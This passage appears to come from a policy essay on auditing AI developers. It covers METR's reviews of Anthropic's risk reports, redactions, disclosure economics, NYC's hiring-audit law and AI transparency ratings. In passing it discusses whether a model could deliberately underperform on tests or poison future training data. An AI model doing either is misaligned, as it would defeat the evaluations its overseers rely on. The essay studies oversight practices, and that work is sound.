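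| Opus 4 adds little risk by poisoning future training data | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.1 falls within the report's scope | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |

METR found no critical issues, which are those that would have made it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Non-critical issues are significant, but METR does not think they significantly affect that conclusion.

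METR raised a minor issue about vague evidence on Opus 4's training. Anthropic wrote that it had made "very significant efforts" to train the model to perform reliably, and that the model would therefore have difficulty underperforming on purpose. METR replied that Anthropic had not described the training, and that if the training had focused on short tasks, the model might still be able to hold back on long ones. METR recorded that the information was insufficient, without presuming that the model could hold back, and assessed the overall conclusion on the rest of the evidence.

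This is a good way to treat a vague sentence. A reviewer who can give only one verdict has to either pass a poorly documented but true claim, which hides the poor documentation, or fail it, which suggests that the claim is false. Zhao separates a lost log from a policy violation for much the same reason.

Anthropic also fixed some problems before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The public got a better report, but readers who see only the final version may overestimate how well the company documented its case at first.

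METR dealt with this in its next review by keeping both versions. In March 2026, METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and a revised text it received on 3 March. METR explained how its two reviews differed and promised another if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion. It again had access to an unredacted report. METR (2026) considered whether Anthropic had labelled each of the five redactions correctly and whether the public benefit of disclosure would outweigh the drawbacks.

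### May 2026: an inadequate report and a conclusion METR accepted

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR thought it could learn little about the overall risk from the results because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. And Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

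METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey about what a model can do, and rated this a significant issue. A "no" presumably supports the claim that the risk is low, so Anthropic had resolved the gap in its own favor, whether or not it meant to.

An invented example shows how much a single blank can matter. Suppose a developer asks 20 researchers, chosen at random from a large staff, whether a model could do their job. Nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of all staff who would say yes depends on how the developer treats the blank:

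| Treatment of the blank answer | Upper bound on the share who would say yes |
|---|---|
| Count it as a no | 14 percent |
| Leave it out | 15 percent |
| Count it as a yes | 22 percent |

Even if all 20 researchers had answered no, the upper bound would still be 14 percent, so the small sample is a bigger problem than the blank answer. But the blank is much easier to fix, because the developer can ask that researcher again or report 19 answers instead of 20.

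METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied solely on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

A lack of reports is evidence that an event didn't happen only if somebody would probably have noticed and reported it. American courts set a similar condition before they let a party rely on a missing entry in a company's records. Opus 4.6 plausibly meets this condition, because people outside Anthropic had been using it for about three months. A model that only Anthropic's staff could use would be much less likely to meet it.

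The later evidence also can't justify the earlier decision. METR's agreement in May shows that the risk was probably very low, but Anthropic made its argument in February, before much of the evidence that persuaded METR existed. The adequacy grade is therefore a better guide than the final agreement to whether a developer's safety process works.

The February report also shows why counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness. A summary can withhold as much as a redaction, and readers are less likely to notice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comments. Yet Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not assess whether Anthropic should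 have left it out.

### October 2026: a review that Anthropic could have vetoed

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication.

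The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

Even an unused veto makes favorable reviews harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers write 100 reviews, 70 favorable and 30 unfavorable, and developers veto 20 of the unfavorable ones. The public then sees 80 reviews, of which 88 percent are favorable. Published criticism remains credible because the developer could have blocked it. To interpret the praise, readers would need to know how many reviews never appeared. The statement that Anthropic made no redactions shows that this review is intact, but not how many others Anthropic might have blocked.

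Anthropic had already announced better terms for a separate group of reviewers. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Jurkovic and her colleagues agreed to their review before this announcement.

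### November 2026: eleven weeks inside and most of the best evidence removed

METR's longest investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic wanted METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and code output, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive even for METR.

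METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. This power is much broader than the one Anthropic has over the embedded METR staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. The terms allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

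If a reviewer is allowed to say that a company has redacted a report, readers won't mistake the public version for the whole. If the reviewer can also say which findings depend on hidden material, readers can separate the conclusions they can check from those they have to take on trust. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

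But the terms did not let METR publish evidence over Anthropic's objection. If Anthropic objected, METR could still say that evidence was missing, but readers could not judge that evidence for themselves.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number.

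METR said that its report did not achieve transparency about the evidence and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Much of the withheld evidence also had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

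### An argument that outsiders could not finish

A dispute over the benchmark scores soon showed why the redactions mattered. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one Anthropic model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimated from the scores that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

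Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That slightly overstates the case, because METR also published some material from its interviews. But the reply is hard to answer, because METR could say that the hidden evidence had made it take the finding more seriously, and nobody outside could weigh that evidence against Ord's criticisms of the public evidence.

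Outsiders could still test part of the finding. Some people doubted Anthropic's speed-up because it looks smaller in comparison with other companies' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data on this point, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but according to Rodriguez came away convinced. Checks like this can't confirm the 80 percent figure, but they give readers some reason to trust METR's judgment of the evidence readers cannot see.

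### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August public statements about automated research. Anthropic has an early warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor all its internal AI development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for automated AI research from the previous report, so the February and August conclusions may not have concerned the same limit.

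In August Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. When METR worked through the private numbers, it got a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's statement was therefore literally true, but it would also have been true at a speed-up of 1.1. A charitable reader could easily have assumed that the company was well below the threshold, while a strict reader would have correctly concluded only that the speed-up was under 2, possibly just under. The example supports reading vague terms in safety cases strictly, because Anthropic could have prevented the misunderstanding by giving a number and a range.

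According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

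METR was right to be cautious, because an estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 to show whether the company was above or below the threshold. If the uncertainty was similar to that in the October estimate, the true figure could easily have been above 2. A policy that requires precautions unless the developer can show that it is below the threshold would have required them in August, while a policy that requires them only after a crossing is proven would not. In November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had crossed the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its current rate of progress.

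### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement defending the decision by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought the company had made the right call but was still weighing it.

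The roadmap argument is serious. If METR had published a method that doubles the speed of AI research, readers could have checked METR's conclusion, but every competitor could have copied the method. The same problem arises when testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the most convincing evidence of danger may be the model's instructions for making one.

But a developer has an obvious interest in arguing that disclosure would help rivals go faster, because it would also want to keep that information for profit. The two reasons nearly always apply to the same documents, so an outsider can't tell from a redacted page whether Anthropic would have published it if its profits had been the only thing at stake. In October 2025, METR gave readers an independent view of whether the redactions were justified. An independent view matters even more when a company removes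 most of the key evidence.

### When an adverse inference is fair

In November METR received most of what it had asked for. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing an adverse inference when a developer refuses a request without justification, so that inference does not apply to the material METR saw. The public still has to decide how to interpret the redactions.

An adverse inference is a substitute for looking at the evidence. If a company refuses to show a document to anyone, readers can only guess why. An account from a trusted reviewer who has read the document is better evidence than the refusal. METR reported that the hidden evidence made it take the alarming conclusion more seriously. Readers drawing an adverse inference would also have taken that conclusion more seriously, but with far less reason.

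It is also unclear which conclusion would count as adverse, whereas in a lawsuit everyone knows which answer would hurt the defendant. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress that a safety regulator would see as a warning. A rule for AI audits would have to define "adverse" as worse for safety.

Readers can learn a little from the redactions without assuming bad faith. A company that has found a way to speed up its research has more secrets to protect than one that hasn't. Suppose a company with a speed-up would redact heavily 90 percent of the time, and a company without one would do so 60 percent of the time because it has other secrets. Someone who began with even odds of a real speed-up should then raise their estimate only slightly, to 60 percent, after seeing heavy redactions. This inference relies on the same motive for redacting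 that McCandlish gave.

Punishing redactions could also do harm. Producing the jewel in *Armory v Delamirie* would have hurt nobody, but a developer facing a similar presumption might have to publish dangerous information to rebut it. It makes more sense to require disclosure of such information to someone who can keep it confidential than to the public.

The fair treatment of missing evidence therefore depends on who has seen it.

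| Evidence in the November assessment | Who has seen it | What a reader can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in scores on Anthropic's index | The public | Check the analysis and dispute it |
| Detailed analysis of possible bottlenecks | Anthropic and METR | Rely on METR's conclusion, with the uncertainty that METR attaches to it |
| Items that Anthropic considered too sensitive for METR | Anthropic | Leave open any claim that depends on them |

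In the case in the last row, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and another document could have changed it again. METR was right to say it was not confident in this conclusion. A regulator who needed a firm answer would have good reason to insist on the missing items, and to draw an adverse inference if Anthropic still refused to provide them.

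Relying on a reviewer also requires some confidence in its independence. METR depends on donations and does not accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and can decline to invite it back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. As of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August report. If the trust commissioned a review, the managers whose claims are under review would at least not choose the reviewer.

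More people could also see the withheld evidence without it becoming public. After the November assessment, thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic. A second auditor could read it under the same confidentiality terms as METR. Congress and a second auditor would both be unlikely to use it to build a competing model, so if Anthropic refused them too, its argument that disclosure would help rivals would be much weaker and suspicion would be more justified.

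Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. That risk is a reason to choose the second reader carefully. But METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence, and it gave a range of 1.3 to 3, so another team could reasonably have reached a different figure from the same documents.

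## What each default does to disclosure, and who pays for the records

Readers of Anthropic's redacted assessment had to decide how to interpret pages they could not see. A company that expects readers to assume the worst has a reason to redact less. Economists have studied this incentive since the early 1980s, and their models show when a default against the producer leads firms to disclose their records and when it mostly hurts firms that have none.

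### If silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, Grossman in an article on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its system's score and can prove it at no cost, but cannot fake it. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect.

If every developer stays silent, buyers expect a score of 50, so every developer above 50 does better to show its score. The silent ones now range from 0 to 50, so buyers expect 25 from them. That gives everyone between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose, which lowers the expectation to 12.5, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure, a result economists call unravelling.

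Developers in this example disclose because buyers are suspicious of those that don't, even though no law requires it. A charitable default would remove that suspicion. If an auditor treats every undocumented system as fully compliant, a developer with a score of 80 can only lose by showing its records.

Unravelling stops early if developers lose enough by disclosing. Suppose a developer that shows its records loses the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because they reveal a trade secret. Every developer below 20 then stays silent. A developer at exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way, since it gets 20 minus the 10-point loss if it discloses and the silent group's average of 10 if it doesn't.

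### Firms with nothing to show

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) describes another limit. Some firms are silent because they have no evidence, and buyers can't tell them apart from firms that are hiding something.

Suppose half of all developers have no evidence, and their quality also averages 50. The other half disclose only if their score beats what buyers expect from a silent developer. If t is the score at which a developer is indifferent, then t must equal the average quality of everyone who stays silent:

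t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

The solution is t = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41. Developers who have evidence and score below 41 keep quiet, and buyers treat every silent developer as if it had scored 41. The result depends heavily on how many developers have no evidence.

| Developers with no evidence | Those with evidence hide it if they score below | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers who are hiding a score |
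|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

To draw an adverse inference is to assume that a firm that discloses no records is hiding something. That assumption is nearly always wrong when few firms keep records and usually right when almost all of them do. A logging duty, or free software that keeps good logs, therefore makes the inference more accurate even before anyone applies it.

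It also leads buyers to judge developers that really have no evidence more harshly. In the last row, buyers treat such a developer as a 9, although these developers still average 50. AI agents are probably nearer the top of the table for now, because standard software can drop entries without anyone noticing, as SWE-agent did in most of the runs described earlier.

### Readers are too trusting

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious of silence, and many aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more when it was more accurate.

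In theory, receivers should assume that a silent sender has a 1. In practice, senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to guess, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

If receivers guess 2.5 whenever they see no number, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by hiding it. If 1s and 2s are equally common, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high.

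Playing a guessing game is very different from buying an AI system, and an insurer or a large customer may be more suspicious than a laboratory subject. But readers of system cards seldom find out what a developer left out, so they rarely get the feedback that helped the receivers in the experiment. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

The open verdict helps the company if readers treat "undecidable" as a mild pass. An auditor can reduce this problem by stating whether the company withheld the record, lost it or never made it.

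### A law under which a missing audit proves nothing

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the software treats different sexes and ethnic groups. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

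The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students checked whether 391 employers had posted the required documents. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice and 11 had posted both.

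Those counts can't be turned into a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers the law applied to. The 18 reports would mean that 90 percent had posted an audit if the law applied to 20 employers, but only 9 percent if it applied to 200. An employer without a report might use no such tool, believe that its tool is exempt, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where the students didn't look. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". It is another case of the undecidable verdict, but here the rules created the uncertainty without any record being lost.

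The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios between groups in the reports fell below 0.8, the four-fifths mark described earlier. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer in the Cornell research had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

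We would expect this pattern when firms with good results publish them and firms with bad results can withhold them and be mistaken for exempt firms. *Null Compliance* does not treat the pattern as proof of this, because the tools that employers audited may have been unusually fair.

Hiding a bad result can also cost less than publishing it. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't breach it, but a plaintiff could use that result in a claim under other laws. That risk grew in December 2025, when New York State expressly recognised claims based on discriminatory effect alone (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*).

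More reports appeared over time. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits. We still can't tell whether 44 is a lot, because the number of employers the law covers is unknown.

### What the city made of the silence

The city's consumer and worker protection agency enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, and it received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

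The agency nevertheless told the Comptroller that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. In effect, it adopted a default that favored the employers. A lack of complaints is informative only if people know they can complain and their complaints reach the agency.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Some of the difference arose because the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

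The choice of companies is more troubling because it gives employers a reason not to disclose. Timko and Schmidt note that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so only employers that had posted a report risked this review of their auditors' independence and methods.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Its position may be changing under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 more staff and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

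### Ratings that give no credit for silence

Public ratings of AI companies use a stricter default, and companies can't avoid it by deciding they are exempt. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses its training energy use or the outside parties that tested its model. A developer gets credit for an indicator only if it discloses enough to satisfy that indicator. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

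The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's 95 is not a safety grade. A developer gets the same credit for publishing an alarming risk evaluation as for publishing a reassuring one. Disclosing bad results therefore doesn't lower its score, which is an advantage over Local Law 144.

Companies get a chance to fill gaps before publication. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers sent each company its scores and invited rebuttals. In 2024 they asked companies for reports and discussed their practices with them over several months, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is decent evidence that counting silence against companies can get them to disclose, at least when someone also asks them for the information.

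The effect did not last. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The pressure also did not push every company towards full disclosure, which unravelling would predict. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering.

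Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to grade safety itself. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026), so in practice they reflect a company's openness as well as its safety.

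The survey let companies supply information missing from the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, ten of which fall under information sharing.

The experts chose their own weights, which makes the treatment of gaps hard to predict. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, but the first two got a D− in that category and DeepSeek got an F. There may be good reasons for the difference, but a company could not have predicted its grade for a missing framework. Wan and colleagues' indicators come with written notes on what would satisfy each one, so a company can see which disclosures would raise its score.

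### Who can record the facts

A default against the producer is useful only if the producer could have made the record. For most facts about an AI system, one party can record the fact with almost no effort, while everyone else would struggle to reconstruct it.

| What an auditor may need to know | Who can observe it | Who can record it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained the model, and every test it ran before release | The developer | The developer, as it works |
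| What the agent could open, and who approved its actions | The deployer, meaning the firm that uses the agent | The deployer's servers, at the time of the action |
| Which version of the model answered a request | Whoever runs the model | The same company, in its usage records |
| What happened to the people affected | Those people, and the deployer in part | The deployer, if it gives people a way to report harm |
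| How the system answers a fixed set of questions today | Anyone with access | The auditor |

The last row covers the one area where an auditor needs little from the developer's records. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum be able to send a system their own queries and see the answers. This kind of testing is comparatively cheap, and the same test works after the developer retrains the model. Auditors still need the developer's records to learn what the developer intended and whether it followed good practice.

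Local Law 144 gives the duty to employers, but most of them lease their screening software, and neither they nor the auditors they hire usually have access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Some employers simply posted the vendor's report, so the 18 reports the Cornell study found included only 13 different ones. The city put the duty on employers because it has power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere, a reason that would not apply to a national law.

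Splitting the duty between developer and deployer also creates a gap in the evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that no one party observes the whole chain from a model's test scores to the consequences of using it. A developer may show that its model answers legal questions well, and a law firm may show that its lawyers produce good memos with a tool built on that model. Both studies can be sound, but the first may not support the second if the model, tasks or conditions differ between them.

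Reynolds gives a real case in which evidence about how a product was designed stood in for evidence about how it performed. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of their design, but a later test found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries. Whoever sets the recording duties should therefore also require details that let an auditor link the developer's records to the deployer's, such as the exact model version and the settings in use. Without these details, an auditor might be unable to connect a failure to its cause even if both kept perfect logs.

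### Who should pay

The party that can record a fact with the least time and expense should usually have the duty to record it, and for routine logs it can reasonably pay for the records too. The signed-log firewall described earlier added 8.3 milliseconds to each of an agent's calls, or about 2.3 hours per million calls. An auditor could take longer than that to reconstruct even a few of those calls afterwards.

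Whoever pays for the records at first, some of the cost will reach customers through higher prices. That is fair when those customers benefit from the records, but less fair when one customer wants unusually detailed logs. That customer could pay for them directly.

The party that can keep records most cheaply may also have the strongest motive to leave something out. The firm in the email case can log its approvals for almost nothing, but an accurate log might embarrass it. An independent second record costs more and is worth paying for only where a false log could do real damage. A bank needs one if it lets an agent move money, but a shop that uses an agent to draft its newsletter probably doesn't.

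Whoever pays the auditor may influence the result. *Null Compliance* cites research on pollution control that found false and fabricated data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. AI companies could pay into a common fund that a regulator or industry body uses to hire auditors. The companies would still bear the cost but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

### What a strict default costs

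Record-keeping duties burden small firms most, because much of the cost is fixed. The low estimate for the lightest audit in the frontier proposal is $300,000, which is 30 percent of revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.03 percent for one that earns $1 billion. That proposal concerns only the largest developers, but other rules apply to much smaller companies. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes draft rules in Illinois that would require employers to keep notices and records of their AI use for four years. The underlying law generally applies to any employer with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year.

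Being small doesn't always excuse a company for disclosing little. AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google or Meta, but both finished in the top three of the transparency index.

Keeping detailed records can also invade the privacy of the people in them. In October 2026 a New York City agency proposed a rule to stop companies from trapping customers in conversations with customer service chatbots. WilmerHale reports that companies would have to keep logs of every covered interaction for three years. Those logs could include customers' debts, illnesses and family disputes. A record of when the customer asked for a person, and when one answered, would be enough to settle most complaints and would contain much less personal information.

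Some of the resulting paperwork will help nobody. None of the hiring audits in the Cornell study explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. The students in the study struggled to tell the audits from companies' diversity statements and privacy notices, and only 31 percent of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits. If a reviewer checks only whether a document exists, an employer can satisfy them by posting one that no applicant will understand.

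A duty to publish test results may lead firms to avoid testing, and this is the side effect that matters most for safety. Suppose readers give any model they think is untested a 50, and test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer that may keep its results private can run the test, publish a score above 50 and otherwise let readers think it never tested. It publishes half the time, with an average of 75, and gets 50 the rest of the time, so it averages 62.5. If it must publish every result, it averages 50, the same as without a test, so it has no reason to pay for one.

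The remedy is to mark a developer down for a missing test as well as a missing result. If readers give an untested model a score of only 20, a developer gains 30 points on average by testing, even if it has to publish the result. A regulator could also require the test. Under Local Law 144, an employer can also stop using the software. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Without an audit, nobody knows whether that protected applicants from a biased tool or deprived them of a fairer one.

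### Making a strict default fairer

Record-keeping duties can increase with the possible harm and, where that harm is modest, with the size of the firm. A small firm whose agent sends routine emails might keep only the approver, recipient, file and time of each approval. Size should matter much less for a dangerous system, because a small developer's model can do as much damage as a large developer's. If a small developer can't afford the records for a dangerous system, a public subsidy makes more sense than an exemption.

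Firms also need notice of which records they must keep and of any inference a reviewer is about to draw. The second kind takes little effort to give. When the Cornell team emailed employers to check its findings, 26 replied, and the replies revealed two audit reports the students had missed. An auditor who had drawn an adverse inference without asking would have been wrong about both.

In the same emails, 23 of the 26 employers said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. The city could address this by requiring every employer that uses screening software to post either an audit or a short statement of why its tool is exempt. Posting neither would then be a violation that anyone could see. The city could check a sample of the exemptions and set a separate fine for false statements. A public register would save job seekers from having to search company websites.

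Safe harbours, which protect a firm from liability if it meets set conditions, can make honesty less risky. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered one to employers who publish a bias audit. Connecticut's new AI law offers partial protection. According to National Law Review, evidence of anti-bias testing can be considered when someone brings a discrimination claim, which gives firms a reason to test. Protection should depend on acting on the results, because otherwise a firm could find a serious bias, do nothing about it and still be protected.

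A safe harbour for lost records is harder to design because dishonest firms could also use it. A firm that knows of a violation can already gain from losing its log, and waiving the record-keeping penalty would increase that gain. The waiver should therefore go only to a firm that had reasonable backups and reported the loss before anyone asked for the record. The firm should also have to show that the loss did not selectively remove unfavourable entries, for instance by showing that a failed disk destroyed a whole month of logs. Even then, the waiver should cover only the penalty. The firm in the email case could avoid a fine for losing its March log, but it still could not tell clients that a person had approved every email.
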